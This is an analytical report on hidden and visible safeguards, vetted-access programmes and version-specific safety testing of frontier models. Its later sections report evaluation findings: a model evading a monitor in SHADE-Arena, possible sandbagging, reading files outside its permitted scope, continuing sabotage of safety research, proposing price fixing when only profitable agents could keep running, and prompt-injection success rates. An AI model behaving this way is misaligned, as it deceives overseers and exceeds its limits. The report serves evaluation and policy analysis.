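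Secrecy also removes a way of correcting mistakes. When a visible filter blocks harmless work, users complain, and the developer can use the complaints to improve it. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, and a developer could gradually widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing. The secrecy mattered especially to safety researchers, because training models to be safe and studying their internal workings can closely resemble frontier development. Almost none of the LessWrong writer's friends in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, which made them hesitate to use Fable at all.

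This last harm does not depend on how rarely the safeguard is active. thezvi, who thinks Anthropic is entitled to restrict such work, argues that a visible drop to a weaker model in 0.3% of cases would do less harm than a hidden one in 0.03% if the hidden one made 10% or 50% of organisations suspicious. The percentages are his guesses, but the reasoning is convincing. Users already had some reason for suspicion. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had faced complaints after quietly changing Claude Code in ways that developers said had made it worse (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

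Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, as saying that Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path". He argued that Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so AI would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the episode strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety as a pretext for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, expected such limits to slow science more widely, including the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease. For that to happen, the safeguard would have to catch much more than Anthropic intended, since medical research seldom involves designing AI chips or pretraining a frontier model.

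### The reversal and its price

Anthropic apologised late on Wednesday 10 June and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now lead to a visible fallback or refusal, as in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic rewrote the system card on 11 June to reflect the change.

The company warned that the change would cause more false positives. People can work around a visible safeguard more easily, so it has to apply more broadly until the classifier improves. The revised section no longer gives the 0.03% estimate and says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

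One of the LessWrong commenters was soon checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when a request was passed to Opus 4.8. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without being notified. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how easily an expert can fail to notice a lower-quality answer.

Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for some refusals. Its developer documentation now lists frontier language model work as a category of refusal, and the company charges for refusals in this category and some others, including biology, even when the model has produced no output. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. They make repeated attempts more expensive without hiding anything, but a user with a harmless request may now have to pay for a refusal.

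### What a notice does not settle

The notice addresses the objection about corrupted research because users know when a weaker model has replied and can discount the answer, report a mistake or take the work elsewhere. The notice mostly settled the matter for thezvi. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the notice and said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

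The objection about competition remains. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build programs that compete with Microsoft's own. The comparison leaves out the safety argument, since a rival word processor is not dangerous. But it identifies a conflict of interest, because Anthropic decides which work is too risky to assist and profits when competitors can't use its best model for that work.

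Anthropic also decides what counts as competing work. Its consumer terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, that could cover a student training a small image classifier. The safeguard is much narrower, but Anthropic also decides what it targets, and users who think it has flagged them wrongly must appeal to Anthropic.

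The restriction also fits the concern behind it poorly. Anthropic says it worries about developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own, but the classifier screens requests by subject, so it treats careful and reckless laboratories alike. Anthropic's trusted-access programmes could distinguish between them, but those programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences.

It is also unclear how much acceleration the safeguard prevents. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and saw no sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress due to AI. A smaller speed-up could still be valuable to a rival, so these findings don't refute Anthropic's concern, but they make it harder to justify a hidden safeguard that left many researchers unsure whether they could trust the model.

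In its June statement, Anthropic promised a notice every time this safeguard is triggered. It also said that users should have "visibility into the safeguards we have in place". This principle is broader, but it is less specific than a ban on hidden safeguards, and customers have no direct way to check that Anthropic follows it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers can find the switch in the logs when Fable 5 visibly falls back to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, but hidden weakening may not leave such a record.

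Outsiders would find it just as hard to tell whether other developers secretly weaken answers. According to thezvi, every AI company already limits some outputs invisibly, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. But that training generally affects everyone who uses the model, whereas Fable's safeguard applied only to people doing certain kinds of work. Outsiders learned of the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it, and the reaction gave other companies a reason not to disclose similar ones. But companies also have a reason to disclose them, according to one LessWrong commenter, because the damage to a company's reputation would be ten times worse if an employee exposed a secret safeguard.

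## Who may use the less restricted version

People whose work keeps setting off the filters can ask the developer to lift some of them. In the example OpenAI published in May 2026, the notice about a blocked security request also showed the user where to apply. Anthropic began by choosing its own partners, and since October it has taken applications for its Mythos models as well.

### OpenAI's levels of access

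OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026 and added higher levels in April, each with stricter checks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

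By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. The middle one, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, covered most of a defender's routine work, such as finding and ranking flaws, analysing malware, taking compiled programs apart and checking repairs. At that level, OpenAI still blocked password theft, hiding from detection, spreading malware and attacks on other people's systems. In OpenAI's sample requests, only the top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went ahead with a test on a live target. The published request gave the target's web address but not its owner, so the model couldn't tell whether the test was authorised. At that level, OpenAI relied on its vetting of the customer.

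In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. All the leading models had often been refusing defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue offers the general model, which was then GPT-5.6 Sol, without its external cybersecurity filters. Red offers the specialised models and requires separate approval. Individual applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security for others. The last factor probably favours people who already have a reputation or look after an important system.

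OpenAI published another comparison with the August launch. It asked the models for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without its filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied the program, although in May OpenAI had listed credential theft among the things it blocked even for vetted defenders. Professional testers write such tools to learn what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but criminals use similar ones to steal accounts, so the customer's honesty matters even more at this level.

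Approval for the highest tier, Daybreak Red, doesn't guarantee immediate access to the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. It rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical" and offered the model first to selected Red customers, with the rest to follow, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). All Red organisations can use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

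### Anthropic's chosen partners and its applicants

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners. According to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026), they were mostly American companies and included Amazon, Nvidia and Google, which develops rival models. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to about 200. Some news reports wrongly give 150 as the total. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) listed power, water, healthcare and communications companies among the new members. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

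Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and required them to meet its security requirements. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Choosing partners by potential damage favours companies whose code many others depend on. A town's water company would benefit only indirectly, when its suppliers repaired the software it uses.

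The application route came later, through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program originally had one level of access, which relaxed the filters on the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
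| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised trial attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised trial attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but high demand is causing delays | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

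All three tiers include Mythos 5.2 with different filter settings, so an outsider can no longer tell from the name "Mythos" which restrictions are off. A defender on the lowest tier and a professional attack team use the same weights, but Anthropic approves only the attack team to write exploits.

The checks become more demanding with each tier. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its registration number and describes its security work. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testers must show that the company has an established security programme, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and that the team has relevant skills. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. It must also provide public information about its services, along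 with a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public register.

Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and anything that causes physical damage. It also bans any request with "stated malicious intent", but this rule can catch only people who reveal what they are planning. Anthropic warns legitimate users that the filters may block some of the work their tier allows.

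### Biologists get a separate key

The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity filters, so a security team with the highest tier still can't use Mythos 5.2 for restricted biology. Anthropic planned its life sciences programme to work the same way, changing only the biology filters. This separation limits the damage if the company approves the wrong person or someone steals an account. Someone whose work covers both fields, such as a specialist in the security of laboratory equipment, would presumably need both approvals.

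Biologists have waited longer for access. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme that the company was setting up with the US government and that had just enrolled its first participants. Other biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models for professional research. The programme was invitation-only in September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). By November, researchers could apply (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

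OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits the company's biology programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* permit uses including vaccine and drug development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching. The programme has no route for independent biologists to apply, although independent security researchers can apply to Daybreak.

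The difference has a practical reason. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to biological AI tools, points out that research institutions already vet their staff through hiring, training, and safety and ethics reviews. A developer can build on those checks. Security research has fewer such institutions, and many people who find serious flaws work alone.

### Checking people and watching what they do

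*Know Your Scientist* borrows its method from banks, which verify new customers and then watch their accounts for signs of money laundering. It argues that neither step is enough by itself, because a customer who passes an identity check may start misusing the service later, and monitoring can't identify the person behind an unverified account.

A hypothetical example illustrates why the identity check needs support. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are criminals, and the check stops 90% of the criminals. Two criminals then get a model with fewer filters. A stricter check might stop 99% of the criminals, reducing the expected number admitted to 0.2, but also turn away 499 defenders, or 5% of the honest applicants. Adding monitoring to the first check may catch the two criminals without turning away so many defenders.

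An attacker can also skip the check by stealing an approved account. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a team of 75 loses at least one is

1 − 0.999⁷⁵ ≈ 7.2%

Across 200 such teams, one would expect about 15 stolen accounts a year, which is a good reason to limit the number of users. Anthropic enforces its limits strictly. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its teams on the console lose access until it removes someone.

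Both companies also require stronger logins. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device that completes a login only on the genuine website, so a password stolen through a fake page is not enough to log in. Anthropic's partners must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network connections.

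Many of these safeguards rely on customers to report accurately. Anthropic can enforce some settings in its own software, such as when a key expires, but it asks organisations to attest that they have background checks and network controls. A careless customer could attest to measures it doesn't have.

Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from Fable and Mythos by default, including traffic through other companies' cloud services, and uses it for monitoring. Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at this data and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The Cyber Verification Program also requires people to review warnings from automatic monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this review, so Anthropic excludes most Bedrock customers from the programme.

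Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it when they use the programme's models for internal work. Filters can still screen their requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored record to search if it later learns of a new kind of misuse. Anthropic plans a system that would store data in the customer's own cloud account and let automatic monitoring run there. Even with the normal 30-day retention, Anthropic would never have the full record of an attack spread over several months at once.

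Vetting users also doesn't prevent mistakes by the model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. One outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, an incident that Anthropic rated as low severity. An honest customer could therefore start a test that spreads to someone else's system. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and advises Daybreak customers to run its models in isolated environments and to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions before the models take them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

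All these controls work only while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. A thief who copied the weights would need no account, and Anthropic would have no traffic to monitor. Further training could then weaken the model's refusals, as it did with gpt-oss. Limiting Mythos to a few vetted customers doesn't reduce this risk much, because the public version, Fable, has the same weights. Every server that runs Fable therefore needs the same protection as those that run Mythos.

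### Access through a finished product

A developer can let many more people benefit from a restricted model by sharing only its results. Claude Security, a code-scanning tool, switched to Mythos 5 in August and now runs on Mythos 5.2. The tool refuses customers' requests to carry out attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*.

Other companies can offer something similar after a separate approval for each service. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, a security firm's staff use the model and give the client only work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", the client uses the firm's software but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic so far permits this only for defensive work and doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own prompts. Axios reported that OpenAI began a comparable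 scheme in June, which lets vetted security vendors build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into what they sell. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of the scheme in August.

This kind of access suits hospitals and small towns better than having their own logins, because few of them employ anyone who could check whether a reported flaw is real. It also removes the easiest forms of misuse, since the client can't ask for an exploit. An attacker could still scan someone else's code and use the list of flaws. But Fable 5.1 and its successor already let anyone search source code for flaws, so a scanning tool based on the same weights probably adds little danger.

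### The case for giving defenders a head start

OpenAI argues that criminals will eventually have similar models, so defenders should use the time before then to find and repair their flaws. For any one flaw, the head start is long enough if

time to find + time to repair + time to install < L

where L is how long it takes attackers to get a comparable model. If O'Brien and colleagues' estimate for open-weight models still holds, L is roughly six to twelve months. A browser flaw might take a week to find, three weeks to repair and two weeks to reach most users through automatic updates, which is well within that time. A hospital device that gets an update every two years would miss it. Publishing a repair can even make things worse for such a hospital for a while, because attackers can study the change to learn what was wrong.

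There is good evidence that the restricted models find serious flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined. Google issued a fix after OpenAI reported them. OpenAI also found over 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system and three critical ones in a widely used database. In November it announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. These results are more convincing than a benchmark score because the flaws were in software already in use, and Mozilla judged the severity of the Firefox flaws.

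OpenAI's own staff did much of this work, though, so it is weaker evidence of what outside defenders achieve with their access. In a testimonial OpenAI chose for its launch, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. A better test would compare how quickly similar organisations repaired their systems with and without access, but neither company has published one.

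Another result shows the danger of giving access to the wrong person. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. With the same supporting software, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working exploits for 166. An attacker with access to GPT-6 Cyber could immediately use such exploits on any computer that hadn't been patched.

### Who is left out

Access to these models has become a commercial advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete for permission to use a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reports that OpenAI's launch partners for GPT-5.5-Cyber included large vendors such as Cisco, CrowdStrike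 and Palo Alto Networks. A smaller rival might build a worse product only because it lacks access.

The developers also have a financial interest in how they divide access. Axios points out that the tiers let them make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals, at a time when both developers are considering selling shares to the public. This interest doesn't show that they choose unfairly. Anthropic now publishes its requirements, which lets applicants prepare and is fairer than two months of private lobbying. But the company still makes the decision and can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the published terms offer no appeal to anyone outside the company.

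Vetted access may leave small organisations and volunteers less protected. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) argues that it protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no security budget. The maintainers of those projects may face attacks by automated tools without equally good tools of their own.

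Both developers have offered money and credits in reply. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, and SecurityWeek reported that the company was starting with a small number of larger pilot grants. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also ask for credits, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying doesn't guarantee funding or access.

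These offers weaken the objection about cost more than the one about labour. An open-source maintainer can now apply to Anthropic as an individual and expect an answer in about two days. The maintainer still has to read every report, check whether it is correct and repair the program without breaking it. If better models mainly produce more reports, free access could increase the backlog. Some of Anthropic's grants pay for repairs and for reusable ways to automate them, which seems to address the labour problem better than credits for scanning alone.

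Anthropic lets independent researchers apply only for Defense Access, while companies can apply for more. Someone who works alone and writes exploits to prove that a flaw is serious therefore doesn't qualify for the tier that covers exploit development. OpenAI, by contrast, said in August that approved individuals could use both Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's stricter rule is easier to defend for the most dangerous work, because colleagues in an organisation may notice misuse and the developer can hold the organisation legally responsible. But the rule also excludes some of the people who are best at finding flaws.

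In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting these abilities to "a small number of selected organizations", arguing that national resilience depends on a wide range of defenders. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together. Anthropic now accepts individuals, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Access now seems to depend more on how dangerous the particular model is than on either company's general philosophy.

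For defenders outside the United States, access depends partly on the US government. Anthropic consulted the government about expanding access to Mythos 5, set up the life sciences programme with it and reviews every application for Specialized Access jointly with it. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access to test its own control systems must therefore pass a review in which a foreign government takes part. Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that later expansions would also include organisations overseas. Ten days after that announcement, a US directive interrupted the access that overseas organisations already had.

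## What a test of one version shows about the others

Most of what Anthropic published in June 2026 about the safety of Fable 5 came from tests of Mythos 5. The company named the version behind each result, but readers must still work out which results apply to the public product. If Mythos 5 lacks an ability, Fable 5's weights lack it too, but good behaviour by Mythos 5 doesn't guarantee that Fable 5 will behave well.

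### Ability carries over in one direction

Call A the set of tasks that a model's weights can complete with the best instructions, tools and effort. A filter can only take tasks away, so everything in G, the set of tasks a user can get done, is also in A:

G ⊆ A

If Mythos 5 can't build a certain kind of exploit however well the testers set it up, Fable 5's weights can't either, because they are the same weights. Fallback complicates this slightly. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which has its own set of abilities, B, so a Fable 5 user can draw on both sets:

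G ⊆ A ∪ B

A tester therefore has to rule out a danger in both models to rule it out in Fable 5. For hacking, this adds little work because Opus 4.8 is much weaker than the other model.

| Test result | What follows for the other version |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 fails after thorough testing | Fable 5 will fail too, unless Opus 4.8 can do the task |
| Mythos 5 succeeds | Fable 5's weights can do the task, but the filters may stop a user from getting it |
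| Fable 5 succeeds without fallback | Mythos 5 can do the task |
| Fable 5 fails | Nothing, because a filter may have intervened |

Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. This was the right choice for setting an upper limit on Fable 5.

Showing that a model can't do something is hard, though. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. With the standard instructions, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. After an automated search for better instructions, it succeeded 9.2% of the time. A tester who stopped at the first result might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

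### Testing with the refusals removed

Trained refusals can hide an ability just as filters can. In September, Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 run two simulated social media campaigns. It scored 29.5 out of 32 on the one meant to discourage voting and 28.5 on the one meant to inflame social divisions. The fully trained model refused to take part, so testing only that version would have shown nothing about how well the model could run such campaigns.

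But a helpful-only version has had different training, so its weights differ slightly from the product's. Anthropic used Mythos 5's earlier helpful-only version for both the expert trials and the automated tests on known biological weapons. The automated tests on designing new biological sequences didn't provoke refusals, so Anthropic could run them on the finished Mythos 5.

Anthropic's conclusions about biology don't depend only on the earlier version, because it also used the finished model in an exercise on protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert outscored all three teams that had one. Anthropic considered this the strongest single sign that the model could replace rare expertise.

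The difference between versions still matters because the decision was close. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach its threshold for novel weapons, at which a model can stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It expected the two versions to have "broadly similar" abilities but did not compare them directly, so a result this close for one version may not hold for the other.

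The September results suggest how a helpful-only test could understate the danger. Experts working with a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 found overoptimistic plans, large scaling errors and figures that were guesses. Anthropic cited poor calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch among its reasons for placing the model below the threshold. Anthropic saw some of these faults in the finished model too, but wrote that they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the finished weights could be more useful to a weapons team than the version the experts tested.

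Testers also have to consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. For Mythos 5, Anthropic checked 2,440 test transcripts for this. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version, and the rest came from tests of Mythos 5 itself, 500 on hacking and 240 on AI research. Another model, Mythos Preview, scored each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort. A researcher then read all nine transcripts that scored above a low cut-off.

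In six of the nine, the helpful-only version considered refusing but attempted the task anyway. In two, it indicated it would not try too hard to get dangerous DNA past the checks that suppliers run on orders. In the ninth, a model rejected a shortcut that would have unfairly raised its score. The helpful-only version thus showed some reluctance in 8 of 1,700 biology transcripts, or about 0.5%. Anthropic discounted this reluctance partly because it didn't seem to make the answers worse.

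This check works best when a model writes down its intention to hold back. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations and found that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. The grading model could also look for poor work, but it had no independent measure of how good the work should have been. The check makes it unlikely that the model often underperformed and openly said so, but it could have missed subtler underperformance.

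Anthropic also ran about 1,450 simulated sessions to see whether removing the refusals had changed the model in other ways. The helpful-only version still rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. One of the largest changes was that its actions matched its stated views less often, apparently because it would recognise a request as wrong and then help anyway.

### Behaviour depends on the setting

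A model's behaviour depends partly on its setting, which a developer can change without changing the weights. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics when tested through the programming interface with no standing instructions, and 0.49% in the Claude app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions. It responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests through the programming interface and 98.51% in the app. The weights were the same in both settings, but the instructions were different and the filter settings may have been too.

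Anthropic nevertheless concentrated on Mythos 5 when it assessed alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. In the main audit, two AI models, a helpful-only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself, ran about 2,900 sessions to test Mythos 5 for deception, recklessness, help with crimes and other bad behaviour. Anthropic stated that it focused on the model, not the products or filters built around it, and that most of these tests therefore produced no results for Fable 5.

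A smaller audit did test Fable 5 with its safeguards on. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse in about 440 sessions of up to 50 actions each. The same audit was run on the ordinary Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own filters. Fable 5 was generally the least willing to help, but more than half of its conversations involved fallback to Opus 4.8, so the result reflects the two models together at least as much as Fable 5 alone.

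This audit covered only misuse. To judge whether Fable 5 might undermine work at other AI companies or government decisions, Anthropic treated its behaviour as generally "a mixture" of that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, both of which it had assessed. That is a sensible first estimate, but requests don't fall back to Opus 4.8 at random. Fallback can also happen partway through a job, so Opus 4.8 may have to continue work that Fable 5 began, and tests of each model alone don't cover that handover.

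The UK AI Security Institute came close to testing a handover when it gave each model the record of an AI agent that was already undermining safety research and observed whether the model continued the sabotage. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about handovers from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, though the institute tested only this kind of sabotage and did not design the experiment to study handovers.

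When no filter is triggered, a test of Fable 5 shows how the weights it shares with Mythos 5 behave. The outside tester Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Under the instructions, only the most profitable agents would be allowed to keep operating. Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, which it called "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. None of its requests fell back to Opus 4.8, so Mythos 5 would presumably do much the same with the same instructions.

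In its September comparison, Anthropic directly tested Fable 5.1 with its fallback models and found that their answers made it slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. Anthropic used about 720 simulated conversations, fewer than in the main audit, and did not give the models real software tools. According to paddo, Anthropic found the same effect with Opus 5.

The September finding is compatible with Fable 5's good result in June. Anthropic compared the public version with older models in June and with its unfiltered counterpart in September. Fallback can make a product safer than its predecessors and still introduce some of their faults. The September test used only conversations, so it shows little about long jobs in which the model operates other software.

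### The same filter can work differently on another model

Anthropic's tests of Claude as a web-browsing assistant show how much a safeguard's effect can depend on the model it is used with. Attackers hid instructions in web pages, a method called prompt injection, and Anthropic measured how often each model followed them. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Attacks that worked without safeguards | With the safeguards then in use | With updated safeguards |
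|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were about equally vulnerable. Equivalent safeguards then stopped about 98% of the attacks that had succeeded on Opus 4.8 but only 78% of those that had succeeded on Mythos 5. A tester who assumed from the Opus 4.8 result that the safeguards would work equally well on Mythos 5 would have underestimated the number of attacks that still succeeded by a factor of 13.

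These safeguards were designed to protect users from hidden instructions, so the figures don't apply directly to the filters against hacking and biological misuse. But several groups tested Fable 5's hacking filters on Opus 4.8, with a different probe, and the browser results are a reason to be cautious about such substitutes. Those results also show that a developer can fix a mismatch once it has tested the right combination.

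### Benchmark scores that belong to two models

When fallback is on, a benchmark score for Fable combines the work of two models:

S = (1 − f) × M + f × O

Here f is the share of tasks sent to the fallback model, O is the fallback model's success rate on those tasks, and M is Fable's success rate on the rest. The filters alone can therefore change the score.

On some subjects, the older model supplies many of the correct answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when blocked questions were passed to the older model, Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when they were counted as failures. The difference of 37.62 percentage points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, which made up about 40% of all correct answers. Across all of Vals AI's subjects,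 counting blocked questions as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The filters also explain Fable 5's lower scores after it returned in July. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 solved 54.8% of the tasks on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Anthropic had added the classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often, but the weights were the same.

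These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the new classifier intervened. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 19.5 points in June, so each extra 10% of typical tasks passed to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about 2 points. At that rate, the classifier would have to pass on about half of the tasks to cause a 10-point drop. If it mostly caught tasks that only Fable 5 could do, it could pass on fewer, but still at least a tenth of the total.

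Mercor found essentially no change on its tests of professional services work. This suggests that the classifier caused the drop in other scores, because a general weakening of the model would probably have lowered Mercor's scores too. A benchmark score for a public version should therefore come with a date, and preferably a record of how often fallback occurred.

Fallback had an even larger effect on some tests of prompt injection. In June, Anthropic wrote that "Mythos 5 (and by extension Fable 5)" withstood attacks on AI agents about as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In one of the tests behind that summary, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 alone and 7.03% against Opus 4.8.

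In September, Anthropic published results from Gray Swan's coding attacker with fallback on. The attacker succeeded in 9.70% of attempts against Fable 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. According to paddo's account of the system card, Opus 4.8 had answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The attacker may have changed between June and September, so results from the two months are not exactly comparable. But the scores labelled "Fable" were mostly scores for Opus 4.8, so inferring them "by extension" from another version's results was unreliable.

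In this coding test and the one with a stronger attacker, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. In a summary of the post, paddo writes that this was true of all Anthropic's tests, but paddo's own count for a test of operating ordinary computer programs is 21 of 29 successful attacks. On a larger benchmark of known attacks, Anthropic reports five successes against Fable 5.1, four of them against answers from Fable 5.1 itself rather than the fallback model. The success rates on that benchmark were about the same, at 0.07% when Fable 5.1 answered and 0.06% when the fallback model did.

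The danger from fallback therefore depends on the kind of work. About half of the coding attempts on that larger benchmark involved fallback, compared with less than 10% elsewhere. Most customers rarely trigger the filters, so Mythos is a reasonable guide to how well their version will resist hidden instructions. For a security team whose requests often go to Opus 4.8, the older model's weaknesses matter more.

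### What outside testers received

Outside testers did not all receive the same version of the June model, and some of their results apply only to an unfinished one.

| Tester | Version received | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Early versions of Mythos 5 | Hacking and acting without human help |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its launch filters | Whether experts could jailbreak it |
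| UK AI Security Institute | A pre-release Mythos 5, with its full reasoning visible | Sabotage of safety research, recognising tests and avoiding detection |
| METR | A pre-release Mythos 5, through the programming interface | Ability to do AI research |
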